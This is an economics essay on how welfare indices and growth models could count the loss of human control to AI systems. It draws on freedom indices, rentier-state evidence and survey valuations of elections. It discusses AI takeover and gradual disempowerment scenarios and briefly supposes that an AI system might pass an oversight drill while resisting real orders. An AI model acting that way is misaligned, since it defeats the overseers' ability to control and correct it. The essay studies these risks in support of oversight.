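The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research group, complained that the list counted the death penalty against a country but ignored economic freedom. Governments also had a financial reason to contest a low score, because several donor countries would consider political freedom when they allocated aid, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *UN Development Report Says Freedom Needed to Spur Economic Progress* (1991).

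A year later, UNDP's *Human Development Report 1992* proposed a political freedom index with five parts: personal security, the rule of law, freedom of expression, political participation and equality of opportunity. Experts rated 104 countries, and UNDP published averages for groups of countries instead of individual scores. Countries with a high HDI averaged 84 percent on the index, and those with a low HDI averaged 48 percent.

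UNDP considered combining the five ratings by taking their minimum, their product or their simple average. It called the minimum the most punishing, because a country is then only as free as its worst rating, and the simple average the most forgiving. The product can also be harsh. The published figures match the simple average. If a country ruled by AIs got full marks on every rating except political participation, where it got zero, its simple average would be 80 percent, above the 75 percent that UNDP counted as high freedom. The minimum and the product would both be zero.

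UNDP decided against merging this index with the HDI, partly because a coup can end political freedom overnight, whereas life expectancy and schooling change slowly. A merged index could therefore change suddenly. UNDP also thought a merged index would be unfair to poor countries. A government can stop torturing prisoners however poor it is, but its country's low income would still hold down the combined score. Sudden changes would not be a concern in a locked-in society, because political freedom would stay fixed while the other components could still change.

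UNDP soon dropped both indices and explained why in the 2000 report. The scores rested on judgements, and UNDP had published no evidence that would let readers check them. The parts of the HDI show whether a country needs better schools or better hospitals, but the freedom indices did not show why a country had scored 4 instead of 5, so campaigners could not use them to press for a particular reform.

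These are good objections to the way UNDP built its indices, but expert judgement is hard to avoid. The same report warns that counts of recorded abuses miss repression so thorough that people are afraid to protest or complain. A country may have no political prisoners because it is free or because it has no dissidents left. There would also be no protests to count if a clique had designed its citizens to approve of it.

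### Two later proposals

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economist Joseph Stiglitz to lead a commission on the limits of GDP, with Sen as adviser and Jean-Paul Fitoussi as coordinator. The Stiglitz Commission reported in 2009. ESDN's *12 Stiglitz Sen Fitoussi Commission Recommendations* includes a call for reliable measures of political voice "that can be shown to predict life satisfaction". Statisticians would have to reject a measure under that condition in the case that matters most here, where people have grown content without power, because those with less voice would be no less satisfied.

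The economic historian Leandro Prados de la Escosura went further and built an index. Prados de la Escosura, in *Human Development and the Path to Freedom*, argues that the HDI captures only basic needs because it leaves out agency and freedom. He adds civil and political liberties as a fourth component. Our World in Data's *Augmented Human Development Index* gives the formula as

AHDI = (LEB × EDU × LD × UNY)^(1/4),

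where LEB stands for life expectancy, EDU for education, LD for liberal democracy and UNY for adjusted income. This is a geometric mean. Prados de la Escosura chose it so that a high score on one component would not simply make up for a low score on another.

### Where the freedom scores come from

Anyone building such an index today would probably use freedom data from V-Dem or Freedom House. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, who have rated over 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories. Some of the data go back to 1789. Several experts answer each question separately, and a statistical model combines their answers, adjusting for some experts being stricter than others. V-Dem (2026) publishes five indices based on different ideas of what democracy is, so an index builder can choose one that covers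 more than elections.

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) sets its ratings through discussion. According to the Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026), outside analysts assess 195 countries and 13 territories, using local contacts, news reports and research on the ground. Expert advisers then check their conclusions, and the analysts, advisers and Freedom House staff agree on the published ratings by consensus. A consensus can correct individual mistakes, but it hides how much the analysts disagreed. V-Dem publishes a range of uncertainty around each score, which helps readers judge whether a small difference between two countries is meaningful.

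V-Dem and Freedom House can classify the same country differently. Democracy Without Borders (2026) reports that V-Dem places 74 percent of the world's population in autocracies, including India. Freedom House has rated India "partly free" since 2021, and India is not among the three countries that Democracy Without Borders lists as changing category this year (Bolivia, Fiji and Malawi). Counting India as a democracy would alone reduce V-Dem's figure from 74 percent to about 56 percent.

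Experts may also share a bias, which averaging their ratings would not remove. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng suggested that ratings of democracy might be falling partly because experts had become more pessimistic. They looked at more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. V-Dem researchers replied that such indicators miss the subtler ways in which governments weaken democracy. Their reply has some force, since a governing party can lose votes in a fair count even after it has captured the courts.

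Critics have long accused Freedom House of favouring American allies, partly because the US government provided so much of its funding. Donors to its 2026 edition include Google and Meta, though Freedom House says it is committed to editorial independence. If it also rated how much control people keep over AI systems, donations from companies that build those systems would be a more direct conflict of interest.

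### Weights from surveys

Giving every component the same weight is as much a value judgement as any other choice of weights. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, would let the public choose the weights. They had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of bundles of different aspects of life, and used the answers to estimate how much a small improvement in each aspect is worth relative to the others. Happiness and life satisfaction got high weights, but so did aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedoms.

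This is evidence that many people want more than happiness, but it concerns small changes for people who already have most political freedoms. We can't infer from it how much people would value avoiding the loss of all control over their government, just as we can't infer from the price of a glass of water what someone would pay to avoid dying of thirst.

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, asked people in Brazil, France and the United States to choose between imaginary societies that differed at random in incomes, inequality, institutions (including free elections) and other features. On average, people preferred a society without free elections only if their own income at least tripled. All three countries had an authoritarian minority, but the researchers thought it very unlikely that offers of money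 or other goods could turn it into a majority.

That price implies a control share, κ. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, tripling an average American's consumption adds two thirds of a point to flow utility, so the control term would be about 0.67. In the test case, κ would be about 10 percent (13 percent with log utility and 7 percent with γ = 3). This is several times the 2 percent that the laboratory premium implied. It is still too low to make the average respondent prefer today's world to the test case, since someone who would give up elections for three times the income would presumably also give them up for ten times the income.

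*The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026) extended the experiment to Argentina, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Africa, the United States and the cities of China and India. Most countries had about 2,000 participants, each of whom compared eight pairs of societies. Free elections raised the chance that participants chose a society by 9 percentage points in China, 10 in India, 15 in Singapore, about 25 in the United States and 49 in Argentina. The value people placed on income and safety varied much less across countries.

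Americans would give up elections for extra income equal to two or three times the national average (two in the abstract, three in the introduction). Chinese participants would do so for a quarter to a third of the average. Someone who would accept a quarter more income has a control term of 0.2 and a κ of about 3 percent in the test case. The American figure is partly extrapolated, because an American on an average income would need a total of three or four times that income, and no society in the experiment offered more than 2.8 times.

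The country a participant lived in accounted for over half of the explained variation in how much people valued elections, compared with about a quarter for income and safety. So if each country's own citizens set the weight on elections, the countries without them might lose the fewest points for lacking them. Chinese participants may really care less about voting, may have adapted to life without it, or may have been careful about what they said in an online survey. The experiment can't separate these explanations. An index that compares countries needs one weight for all of them, and whoever chooses it has to decide whose preferences count.

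The experiment also described a milder loss than the one in the test case. Participants read that a society had no free elections to choose its national government, but not that this would last forever or that no human could overrule the government. But some participants may have assumed that a government without elections would jail its critics, a danger that people in the test case need not face. The true welfare loss from permanent powerlessness could therefore be higher or lower than the survey figure.

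### How the combination rule prices freedom

Suppose a country scores 0.95 on income, health and education but only 0.10 on freedom. The table shows its overall score under four rules, each of which gives equal weight to the components it includes. It also shows how much income the country could lose without lowering its overall score if its freedom rating rose from 0.10 to 0.11. I calculate this loss using the HDI's income scale, which is logarithmic and runs from $100 to $75,000 a year, so 0.95 is about $54,000.

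| Rule | Overall score | Income cut offset by the rise in freedom | Overall score if freedom is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom left out | 0.95 | None | 0.95 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.74 | 6% | 0.72 |
| Geometric mean | 0.54 | 44% | 0.30 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | More than 99% | 0.01 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a point of freedom is always worth the same number of points of income, whereas under the geometric mean it is worth more the less freedom a country has. The geometric mean's approach seems right in principle, but a 44 percent cut in income is a very large loss to accept for a change in freedom that experts could barely detect. The geometric mean is also most sensitive among harsh autocracies, where experts would find it hardest to say which of two countries is less free. As the last column shows, lowering the country's freedom rating from 0.10 to 0.01 would reduce the geometric mean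 by 0.24, while lowering it from 0.95 to 0.86 would reduce it by only 0.02.

The arithmetic mean can also imply strange trade-offs between freedom and income. Suppose that losing free elections lowers a country's freedom rating from 0.80 to 0.10. With equal weights, its income score would have to rise by 0.70 to compensate, which on a logarithmic scale means about a hundred times the income. People in the surveys wanted about three times the income. To match their answers, freedom would need roughly a quarter of the weight of income, or 7 percent of the total. To match the Chinese participants' answers, it would need less than 2 percent. With a geometric mean and equal weights, the income score would have to rise eightfold, so no country that is already rich could make up the loss.

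The upper limit on the income scale can matter as much as the weights. UNDP counts no income above $75,000 because it holds that more adds almost nothing to human development. If an average American's $40,000 of consumption is treated as income, it scores 0.91. The $400,000 in the test case would score 1.25, but the limit holds it at 1. As before, freedom falls from 0.80 to 0.10, and health and education stay the same. With an arithmetic mean, the test case ranks below today's world if freedom has more than 4 percent of the total weight. Without the limit on income, freedom would need more than 14 percent. So at the 7 percent weight that matches the 2023 survey, the test case ranks below today's world only if the index keeps the limit.

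### Elections that no longer decide anything

Even a well-chosen weight won't correct the index if the freedom rating stays high while people gradually lose control to AI systems. In a democracy where this happened, parties could still compete, newspapers could criticise ministers and every vote could be counted honestly. But ministers might adopt whatever the AI systems recommended, because they could no longer judge the advice or run their departments without it. A new government would then do much the same as the old one. Experts rating the country on its elections, press and courts would still have good reason to place it near the top.

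Freedom House asks whether elected leaders determine the government's policies, which comes close to measuring human disempowerment. But the question is worth only 4 points out of 100, so a country that lost all four and earned every other point would still score 96.

To measure control, researchers would need to find out whether votes and orders still change what happens. They could compare each new government's programme with the laws and budgets that followed. They could also record how often officials overrule an AI system, although a low rate may mean either that the officials are powerless or that the system's advice is excellent.

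Drills would separate these cases better. A legislature could order that randomly chosen decisions be reversed and time how long it took. A ministry or a port could run for a week without its AI systems. Auditors could check who has the legal and technical power to replace an AI system, and whether those people could do so if the supplier objected. The results would also address UNDP's complaint about its own indices, because a government could see which test it had failed. Drills would not be conclusive, since an AI system that recognised one might comply with it and still resist a real order.

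Researchers could then multiply the rating for elections by the share of important decisions that elected officials can change. Multiplying makes sense because free elections achieve little if the winners cannot change anything, and power over the AI systems does not help voters if unelected people hold it. With elections at 0.95 and real control at 0.10, the freedom rating is about 0.10. The country in the table would score 0.54 under the geometric mean, whereas an index that counted only its elections would give it 0.95.

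A political freedom rating would still describe only a single year. A shaky dictatorship and one that nobody could ever remove might both score 0.10, although people in the first might be free within a decade. UNDP's 1992 checklist included the prospects of a democracy continuing. An index could include a corresponding entry for a society that has lost control, which would be the chance that people regain it.

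## Checking whether comfort lasts without political power

The test case assumes that people who have lost control of their society stay rich indefinitely. Nobody has observed AI systems governing a rich population, but some oil-exporting countries are a partial comparison. Their governments rely on oil income instead of taxes, and their citizens have little power to replace their rulers. If people in that position tend to become poor, much of the harm of powerlessness is lost consumption, and an economist could measure that loss without deciding what control is worth in itself.

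### Rentier states

In economics, a rent is income from owning something scarce, such as land or an oil field, rather than from working. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, calls a state "rentier" when rents dominate its economy, the money comes from abroad, few people help to produce it, and the government receives most of it. The Arab oil exporters of the 1980s fitted this description closely, since oil brought in more than 90 percent of their governments' revenue but employed only 2 or 3 percent of their workers.

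Giacomo Luciani, who co-edited the book containing Beblawi's chapter, contrasted "allocation" states, which hand out income, with "production" states, which have to tax it. According to Beblawi, citizens who pay virtually no tax demand much less say in politics. In the early 1950s, Kuwait's ruler won over leading families by buying their land at prices that had little to do with its market value. Later, the Gulf governments provided free or very cheap schools and health care, and a government job for most citizens who wanted one.

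The theory's claim about taxes is doubtful. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money. Harsh taxes had caused revolts there, but no pressure for democracy. The theory's claim about spending does not depend on this, since comfort might lead people to accept powerlessness whether or not they pay tax.

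### What rulers pay for obedience

Political scientists call this exchange an authoritarian bargain: citizens give up political influence, and the ruler provides money and services. Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef (2009), in *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains*, model it as a simple game. A ruler controls rents R and decides how much to transfer to N citizens (S) and how far to move policy (x) towards what they want. Citizens accept the offer if it is at least as good for them as an uprising, which succeeds with probability p:

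u(S/N) + v(x) ≥ p[u(R/N) + 1] + (1 − p)v(x_d).

The left side is what citizens get from transfers and policy, and the right side is what they get from an uprising. If the uprising succeeds, they get all the rents and their ideal policy, which scores 1. If it fails, they get no transfers and the ruler imposes x_d, the ruler's favorite policy. The ruler offers just enough to make the two sides equal.

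In the test case p is zero, so only v(x_d) remains on the right. The ruler can then meet the condition by imposing x_d and transferring nothing. Suppose, for example, that rents are worth 100 per citizen, the utility of a transfer is its square root, and the ruler insists on a policy that citizens value at zero. Each citizen gets about 30 if an uprising has an even chance of success, about 1 if it has one chance in ten, and nothing if it has no chance. Larger rents raise the transfer only when p is above zero. A purely selfish ruler whom nobody could remove would therefore not pay for the comfort in the test case.

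Desai and colleagues tested the model on about 80 non-democracies between 1975 and 1999. As they expected, governments with more non-tax revenue spent more on welfare. Ten percent more revenue per person went with about 2 percent more spending, and with slightly weaker political rights. But the results on threats do not fit the model. A threatened ruler should offer both more money and more rights, yet unstable countries spent less on welfare, although they did grant more rights. Countries with large military budgets, whose rulers should have had less to fear from a revolt, spent more on welfare. (In the most repressive countries, this last link was not statistically significant.)

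These measures are crude. The instability index is based on revolutions, ethnic wars and genocides, and a government fighting a civil war may have no money for clinics. Still, the data give no strong reason to expect transfers to disappear as rulers become safer.

### Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Equatorial Guinea

Saudi Arabia, where citizens could not vote on spending, prices or taxes, fits the model better. In early 2011, as uprisings drove out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of spending on jobs, housing and benefits, or nearly $7,000 for each Saudi citizen. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, the government raised the price of fuel, electricity and water. It introduced a value-added tax of 5 percent in 2018 and tripled it in 2020.

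The danger had passed when the king's successor cut spending, but oil income had also fallen, and a democracy might have made cuts too. The government softened the cuts with cash payments for poorer households, and it restored allowances for public employees within a year of cutting them. Most Saudis remained well off by world standards. The episode is good evidence that rulers raise spending under threat, but weaker evidence that they let people become poor when they face no threat.

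Kuwait had the most powerful elected parliament in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. In 2025 the government issued a decree allowing it to borrow again, which members of parliament had blocked for years. It also stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had acquired it through marriage. Losing citizenship threatens a person's comfort because, as Beblawi observed, citizenship in the Gulf is a source of income. During one stock market boom, the Kuwaiti government reserved shares in new companies for citizens, and citizens who did not want the shares sold their right to buy them by handing over their citizenship certificates. A ruler who can take citizenship away can make one family poor without cutting anyone else's benefits, and average consumption would hardly change.

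In Equatorial Guinea, most people had neither political power nor material comfort, and the president's small circle kept the oil money. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Drago and Laine (2025), quotes a comparison with Oman by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, each then had one ruler for decades, and each earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

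Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan had come to power during an armed rebellion. Their comparison suggests that powerlessness doesn't naturally lead to either comfort or poverty. It also suggests that where powerless citizens live comfortably, it may be because they could once threaten revolt, which nobody in the test case could ever do again.

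The Gulf's comfort also excludes most of the people who work there. Foreigners make up about two thirds of Kuwait's population and nearly nine tenths of Qatar's. Beblawi describes laws that reserved most trades and professions for citizens, so a foreigner had to work under the name of a local sponsor, or *kafil*, who took a share of the earnings. An evaluator who looked only at citizens would see a comfortable society without political power and miss the larger group of foreigners, who have less comfort and less power.

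The treatment of migrant workers in the Gulf also suggests that rulers don't always look after the people they need. The Gulf economies could not run without these workers, yet the workers get little, partly because employers and governments can send them home. Citizens contribute much less to production and get much more. Having a recognised claim on the state seems to matter more than being useful, and the state decides who has that claim.

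### The dispute over oil and democracy

These countries might have been undemocratic even without oil. To test whether oil itself helps keep people powerless, Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that a one-standard-deviation increase in reliance on oil exports lowered a country's score on a ten-point democracy scale by 0.49 over five years, after allowing for income, religion, past political system and membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries). States as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points.

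According to a footnote, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when Ross used fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time. Some lasting difference between oil states and other states, such as their history, might therefore explain why oil states are less democratic.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this objection using data from a much longer period, 1800 to 2006. They found no sign that oil makes countries less democratic, and in their main model more oil income went with slightly more democracy. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries one at a time. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of them and to rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

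*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and argued that most of those two centuries could not be used to test oil's effect on democracy. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies took most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and about five times as often as larger producers. The paper also objected that studying oil states alone cannot show how oil affected them. Many became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more.

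Their reply makes a convincing case for a comparison group, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If oil began to matter in 1980, a typical increase in oil income lowered a country's score by about one point on a 100-point scale over five years. If oil began to matter in 1984, the drop was 4.7 points.

Other researchers disagree about where the effect exists. Ross (2015), in a review of the research, considers the evidence robust that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Smith and Waldner (2021) argue that researchers have mistaken the effects of specific historical events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found an apparent curse when they ignored countries' existing institutions. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude that huge oil discoveries have not fundamentally changed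 politics in Guyana.

The decline of oil production may be more relevant to the test case. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries from ten years before their peak in production to twenty years after it. Before the peak, the countries' democracy scores moved in line with those of other oil producers. Fifteen years after it, they were about 9 percentage points above that trend. Government revenue fell by about 10 percent of GDP within a decade, while protests increased and elections became more competitive. This suggests that people in oil states have sometimes gained power because their governments had less money to keep them quiet.

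### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that advanced AI could make every country like an oil state. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think institutions look after ordinary people largely because they depend on them for revenue and for staying in power, and that AI could end both forms of dependence. A government that taxed AI companies to support everyone might also fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI. Drago and Laine therefore expect most people to become poor by default, unlike the comfortable citizens of the test case.

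Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of it in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Norway is their main example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. They doubt that a threat of revolt could protect people from an autocracy with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

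The argument about revenue is weaker, because Gulf citizens have received generous benefits for decades while contributing little revenue. The argument about threats is harder to answer, because without threats, the main reason Eibl and Hertog give for those benefits disappears. The researchers who doubt that oil harms democracy would presumably doubt the analogy too, though oil has never replaced a country's workers and soldiers.

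In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a similar concentration of wealth and collapse of democratic institutions, but treats it as an unlikely but very bad outcome. He thinks AI might instead bring great abundance and more freedom than people have ever had. In an online discussion, one reader complained that *The Intelligence Curse* avoids mentioning extinction, and someone replied that lesser catastrophes are enough to justify work on AI safety.

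### Where oil and AI differ

Comfort is less secure under AI than in the Gulf. Even the most secure oil monarch has to keep soldiers and officials content, but rulers with automated armies and ministries would not have to. Unhappy citizens of an oil state can also emigrate, and the state depends on foreign customers whose own economies run on human work. If a single regime controlled the world, nobody could leave and there would be no outside society to help.

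Oil also runs out, or loses its value when the world stops buying it. AI income might never decline. That would make comfort last longer, but people would lose the chance to regain some power when the income falls, as people in declining oil states have done.

The strongest reason to expect comfort to last is that AI could raise output so much that a small share of it would keep everyone comfortable. Suppose a ruler has log utility and gives the whole population's consumption one hundredth the weight of their own. The ruler would hand over about 1 percent of output. Once output was a thousand times today's total consumption, that 1 percent would give everyone ten times what they consume now. At the 30 percent growth rate that Growiec and Prettner assume after an AI takeover, this would take about 25 years. However, a ruler who gave the population no weight would hand over nothing at any level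 of wealth. Lasting comfort would therefore depend on every later ruler, or every later version of the AI system, keeping a small amount of goodwill.

How far this applies depends on who has taken control. A ruling clique is closest to an oil monarchy, because it would want the wealth for itself. AI rulers might have no use for luxury but want the same land and energy for other purposes, so oil states offer little guidance on what they would do. If values never change but elections continue, voters can still remove a government that makes them poor.

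### Control as protection and control as an end

Control can matter because it protects people's comfort. Amartya Sen made the best-known argument of this kind when he observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had ever had a major famine, since a government that ignored one would be criticized and could be voted out. Control can also matter for its own sake, in which case losing it harms people even if their comfort is safe.

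A consumption-based measure can include the protection if the modeller treats future consumption as uncertain. Suppose that each year in the test case there is some chance that the rulers permanently cut everyone's consumption to $10,000, a quarter of today's American average. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, a year after the cut scores 3, compared with 6.9 without the cut and 6 today. The table shows the average score of a year in the test case at a discount rate of 2 percent. The last column also subtracts 0.67 for the loss of control itself, the value implied by the 2023 survey in Brazil, France and the United States.

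| Annual chance of the cut | Control matters only as protection | Control is also worth 0.67 in itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.2% | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.6% | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 4.9 |

A risk of 0.6 percent a year, or about 45 percent over a century, lowers the test case's score to today's level even for a planner who sees no value in control itself. Jones's AI future includes no such risk, although his framework could. The experience of oil states is a good reason to include the risk but is too limited to estimate its size, because only a few dozen countries have lived on oil, most of them for less than a century.

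In the top row, comfort is certain, so the test case can be worse than its twin under human control only if control is valuable as an end. Evidence from oil states cannot settle whether it is. Someone who finds the test case frightening because rulers rarely stay generous is making a prediction, which evidence could change. But if they would still prefer the twin with comfort guaranteed, the welfare measure needs a separate term for control.

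A modeller who uses both the annual risk and the survey value may count some of the protection twice. The survey stated people's incomes in each imaginary society, but participants may have doubted that unelected rulers would let them keep the money. If so, part of the 0.67 already reflects that risk. A survey could separate the risk from the value of control by asking the same people to choose once with no information about how long the incomes would last, and once after telling them to treat the incomes as guaranteed for life. The second set of choices would give a better estimate of the control term.

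## Putting human control into a growth model

A modeller who has estimated the control term still has to decide where to put it in a growth model. Human control can enter as part of a third outcome beside prosperity and extinction, as a stock that society runs down or rebuilds, or as a limit that no policy may break. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, considers modelling gradual disempowerment essential for finding policies against it, but lists little existing work. It also warns that research on outcomes as extreme as existential catastrophe may be hard to publish, because economists like to study trade-offs.

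### A third outcome

The smallest change to Jones's model adds one outcome. Suppose that adopting AI leads to extinction with probability δ, to comfortable but permanent disempowerment with probability λ, and otherwise to prosperity under human control. These outcomes are mutually exclusive. Write U₀ for welfare without AI and U_AI for welfare with AI and human control. Extinction scores zero. Disempowerment destroys a share κ of welfare, so it scores (1 − κ)U_AI. The expected score from adopting AI is

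(1 − δ − λ)U_AI + λ(1 − κ)U_AI = (1 − δ − κλ)U_AI.

The planner adopts AI if this is more than U₀, which means that

δ + κλ < 1 − U₀/U_AI.

The right side is Jones's original cutoff for extinction risk. A risk of disempowerment therefore counts as κ times an equal risk of extinction.

Suppose λ is 30 percent and there is no risk of extinction. With γ = 2 and unchanged mortality, the cutoff is 4.9 percent, so the planner rejects AI if κ exceeds about 0.16. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff is 29 percent, and the planner rejects AI only if κ exceeds about 0.97, which would mean that a comfortable life without control is worth almost nothing. Near log utility, the cutoff is 35 percent, and the planner rejects AI only if disempowerment is worse than death.

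The 2023 survey in Brazil, France and the United States implied a κ of about 10 percent at γ = 2. A 30 percent risk of disempowerment then counts as much as a 3 percent risk of extinction. The planner adopts AI only if the extinction risk is below about 2 percent, instead of 4.9 percent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent loss of human agency broadly enough to overlap with extinction, so the probability of extinction must be subtracted to get λ. A forecaster who gives the broad event 35 percent, including 5 percent for extinction, has a λ of 30 percent. People might also lose control without AI, for example to an ordinary dictatorship that never falls. If the chance of that is 10 percent and the loss is equally bad, the κ at which the planner rejects AI rises from 0.16 to 0.24 in the case with the 4.9 percent cutoff.

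An evaluator can also give each variant of the test case its own λ and κ, and add the products. The rule assumes that people lose control on the day they adopt AI. If they lose it 30 years later, a discount rate of 2 percent cuts the loss almost in half.

The same change repairs Jones's safety budget, which gave nothing to a project that only made disempowerment less likely. The condition for the best budget becomes

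u′(c) = −[δ′(x) + κλ′(x)]βV.

If κ is 10 percent, reducing the risk of disempowerment by one percentage point is worth about $10,000 per person, a tenth of the value of reducing extinction risk by the same amount.

This approach needs only two new numbers, and anyone can compare the result with Jones's. But it treats disempowerment as a single event with a fixed probability, so it cannot show how a society might gradually lose control or what that society could do to stop the loss.

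### Control as a stock

To model a gradual loss, an economist can make control a state variable, a quantity that carries over from one year to the next as a capital stock does. Let h be the amount of control people have, from 1 for an average American today to 0 in the test case. With v(c) for Jones's flow utility from consumption and b for the control term, the planner maximises

∫ e^(−rt) [v(c) − b(1 − h)] dt,

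subject to

c = y(α) − x,

dh/dt = B(x)(1 − h) − εαh while h is above h_min, and

dh/dt = −εαh once h has fallen to h_min.

As before, r combines discounting and mortality, and α is the share of important decisions that AI systems make. Output y rises with α, but automation erodes control at a speed set by ε. The planner can spend x on rebuilding control, for instance by training officials and keeping departments able to work without AI. B(x) is how fast that spending rebuilds control. When control is below the threshold h_min, the spending has no effect, because people can no longer make the AI systems hand decisions back. Subtracting b(1 − h), instead of adding bh to an unchanged constant, keeps today's score at 6 and avoids counting control twice.

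The shadow price of control, q, is how much total welfare would rise, per unit, if people had slightly more control now. It is a price that nobody pays in a market but that a good plan has to respect. Away from the threshold, the best plan meets two conditions:

u′(c) · y′(α) = qεh, and u′(c) = qB′(x)(1 − h).

Under the first, the planner automates until the benefit of the extra output equals the value of the control that the extra automation erodes. Under the second, the planner spends on rebuilding control until the last dollar restores control worth as much as the consumption it would have bought.

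If conditions are steady, q = b / (r + εα + B). If b is 0.67, as in the 2023 survey, r is 2 percent, and control erodes by 3 percent a year with no rebuilding, then q is 13.4, and one percentage point of control is worth about $5,400 to an average American. At ten times the consumption, with γ = 2, it is worth a hundred times as much, about $540,000. If automating one more decision always adds the same percentage to output, its welfare benefit falls to a tenth as consumption grows tenfold, while the loss of control reduces welfare as much as before. A planner with these values would automate quickly at first and slow down as people became rich.

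That plan works only if people can still slow down. Consider three policies at γ = 2. On the fast path, consumption grows at 10 percent a year and control shrinks by 5 percent a year. On the slow path, consumption grows at 5 percent a year and people keep full control. Under the third policy, society follows the fast path for 20 years, then restores full control at no cost, and consumption grows at 5 percent a year from then on. The table gives total welfare per person for three values of the control term.

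| Policy | Control worth nothing | Control term 0.14 (laboratory premium) | Control term 0.67 (2023 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path forever | 341.7 | 336.7 | 317.7 |
| Fast for 20 years, then restore control | 341.1 | 340.3 | 337.3 |
| Slow path | 335.7 | 335.7 | 335.7 |

The slow path beats the fast path once the control term exceeds about 0.17. Temporarily giving up control would beat the slow path if control could always be recovered, because it secures most of the growth and loses control only briefly. But after 20 years h has fallen to 0.37, and if the threshold is higher than that, society is stuck on the fast path. With the survey's control term, an 8 percent chance of getting stuck is enough to make the slow path best. A planner who thought the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5 would put that chance at 26 percent.

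These results depend on guesses about ε, B and h_min, which nobody has measured, and this is the state variable's main weakness. Its main strength is that a planner can use it to compare policies that the simple rule cannot distinguish, such as slower automation and more spending on oversight.

### Adding or multiplying

The planner's problem above subtracts a fixed amount for lost control, however rich people are. Flow utility could instead be

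v(c) · [1 − k(1 − h)],

so that losing all control removes a share k of each year's well-being. With γ = 2 the choice hardly matters, because flow utility can rise only from 6 to 7. With log utility it matters more. A control term of 1.1, which matches people who would give up elections for three times their income, is 18 percent of flow utility today but only 13 percent at ten times the consumption. In the multiplicative version the share never shrinks.

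A survey could help decide between the additive and multiplicative versions. If utility is logarithmic and an average American would demand three times their income to give up control, the additive version implies that everyone would demand three times their own income. The multiplicative version implies that someone ten times richer would demand about four and a half times theirs.

The multiplicative version gives the wrong sign at very low incomes. At γ = 2 the poorest people's flow utility is negative, and reducing a negative number by a share of itself brings it closer to zero, so in the model losing political control makes them better off. The additive version avoids this problem and is the better default, at least for comparisons that include very poor people.

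Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes an index that multiplies agency, well-being and economic stability, and argues that multiplying them prevents a gain in one from compensating for a loss in another. This holds only when a factor falls to zero. Otherwise gains can still offset losses, since halving agency and doubling well-being leaves the product unchanged. When Kandasamy trained simulated governments, firms and populations to maximise the index, the simulations produced solutions with a lot of automation and little redistribution, which scored well but defeated the purpose of the index. Kandasamy concludes that redistribution needs a separate minimum.

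The index would also give the wrong result in the test case, because its agency component combines free time, employment and adequate wages. Well-paid workers ruled by AIs could get the highest agency score, while a rich democracy in which nobody needed a job would score zero.

### A floor under control

A planner can also leave control out of the utility function and restrict the choice of policies:

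maximise ∫ e^(−rt) v(c) dt, subject to h(t) ≥ h_floor at all times.

Economists face a similar choice with pollution, where a tax sets a price and a cap sets a quantity. A cap is safer when damage rises steeply past some point. A floor on human control is safer for the same reason if control cannot recover once it falls below a threshold. A floor also protects against a badly estimated κ. If κ is based on preferences that AI systems can shape, the price of control might fall just as control became most fragile, but a floor already set in law would not fall with it.

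But a floor implicitly puts a value on control, even though its supporters don't have to state that value. If the slow path were the only way to respect the floor, the planner would give up 1.7 percent of the welfare that the fast path would provide if control were worth nothing. This is the same loss as from a 1.7 percent risk of extinction.

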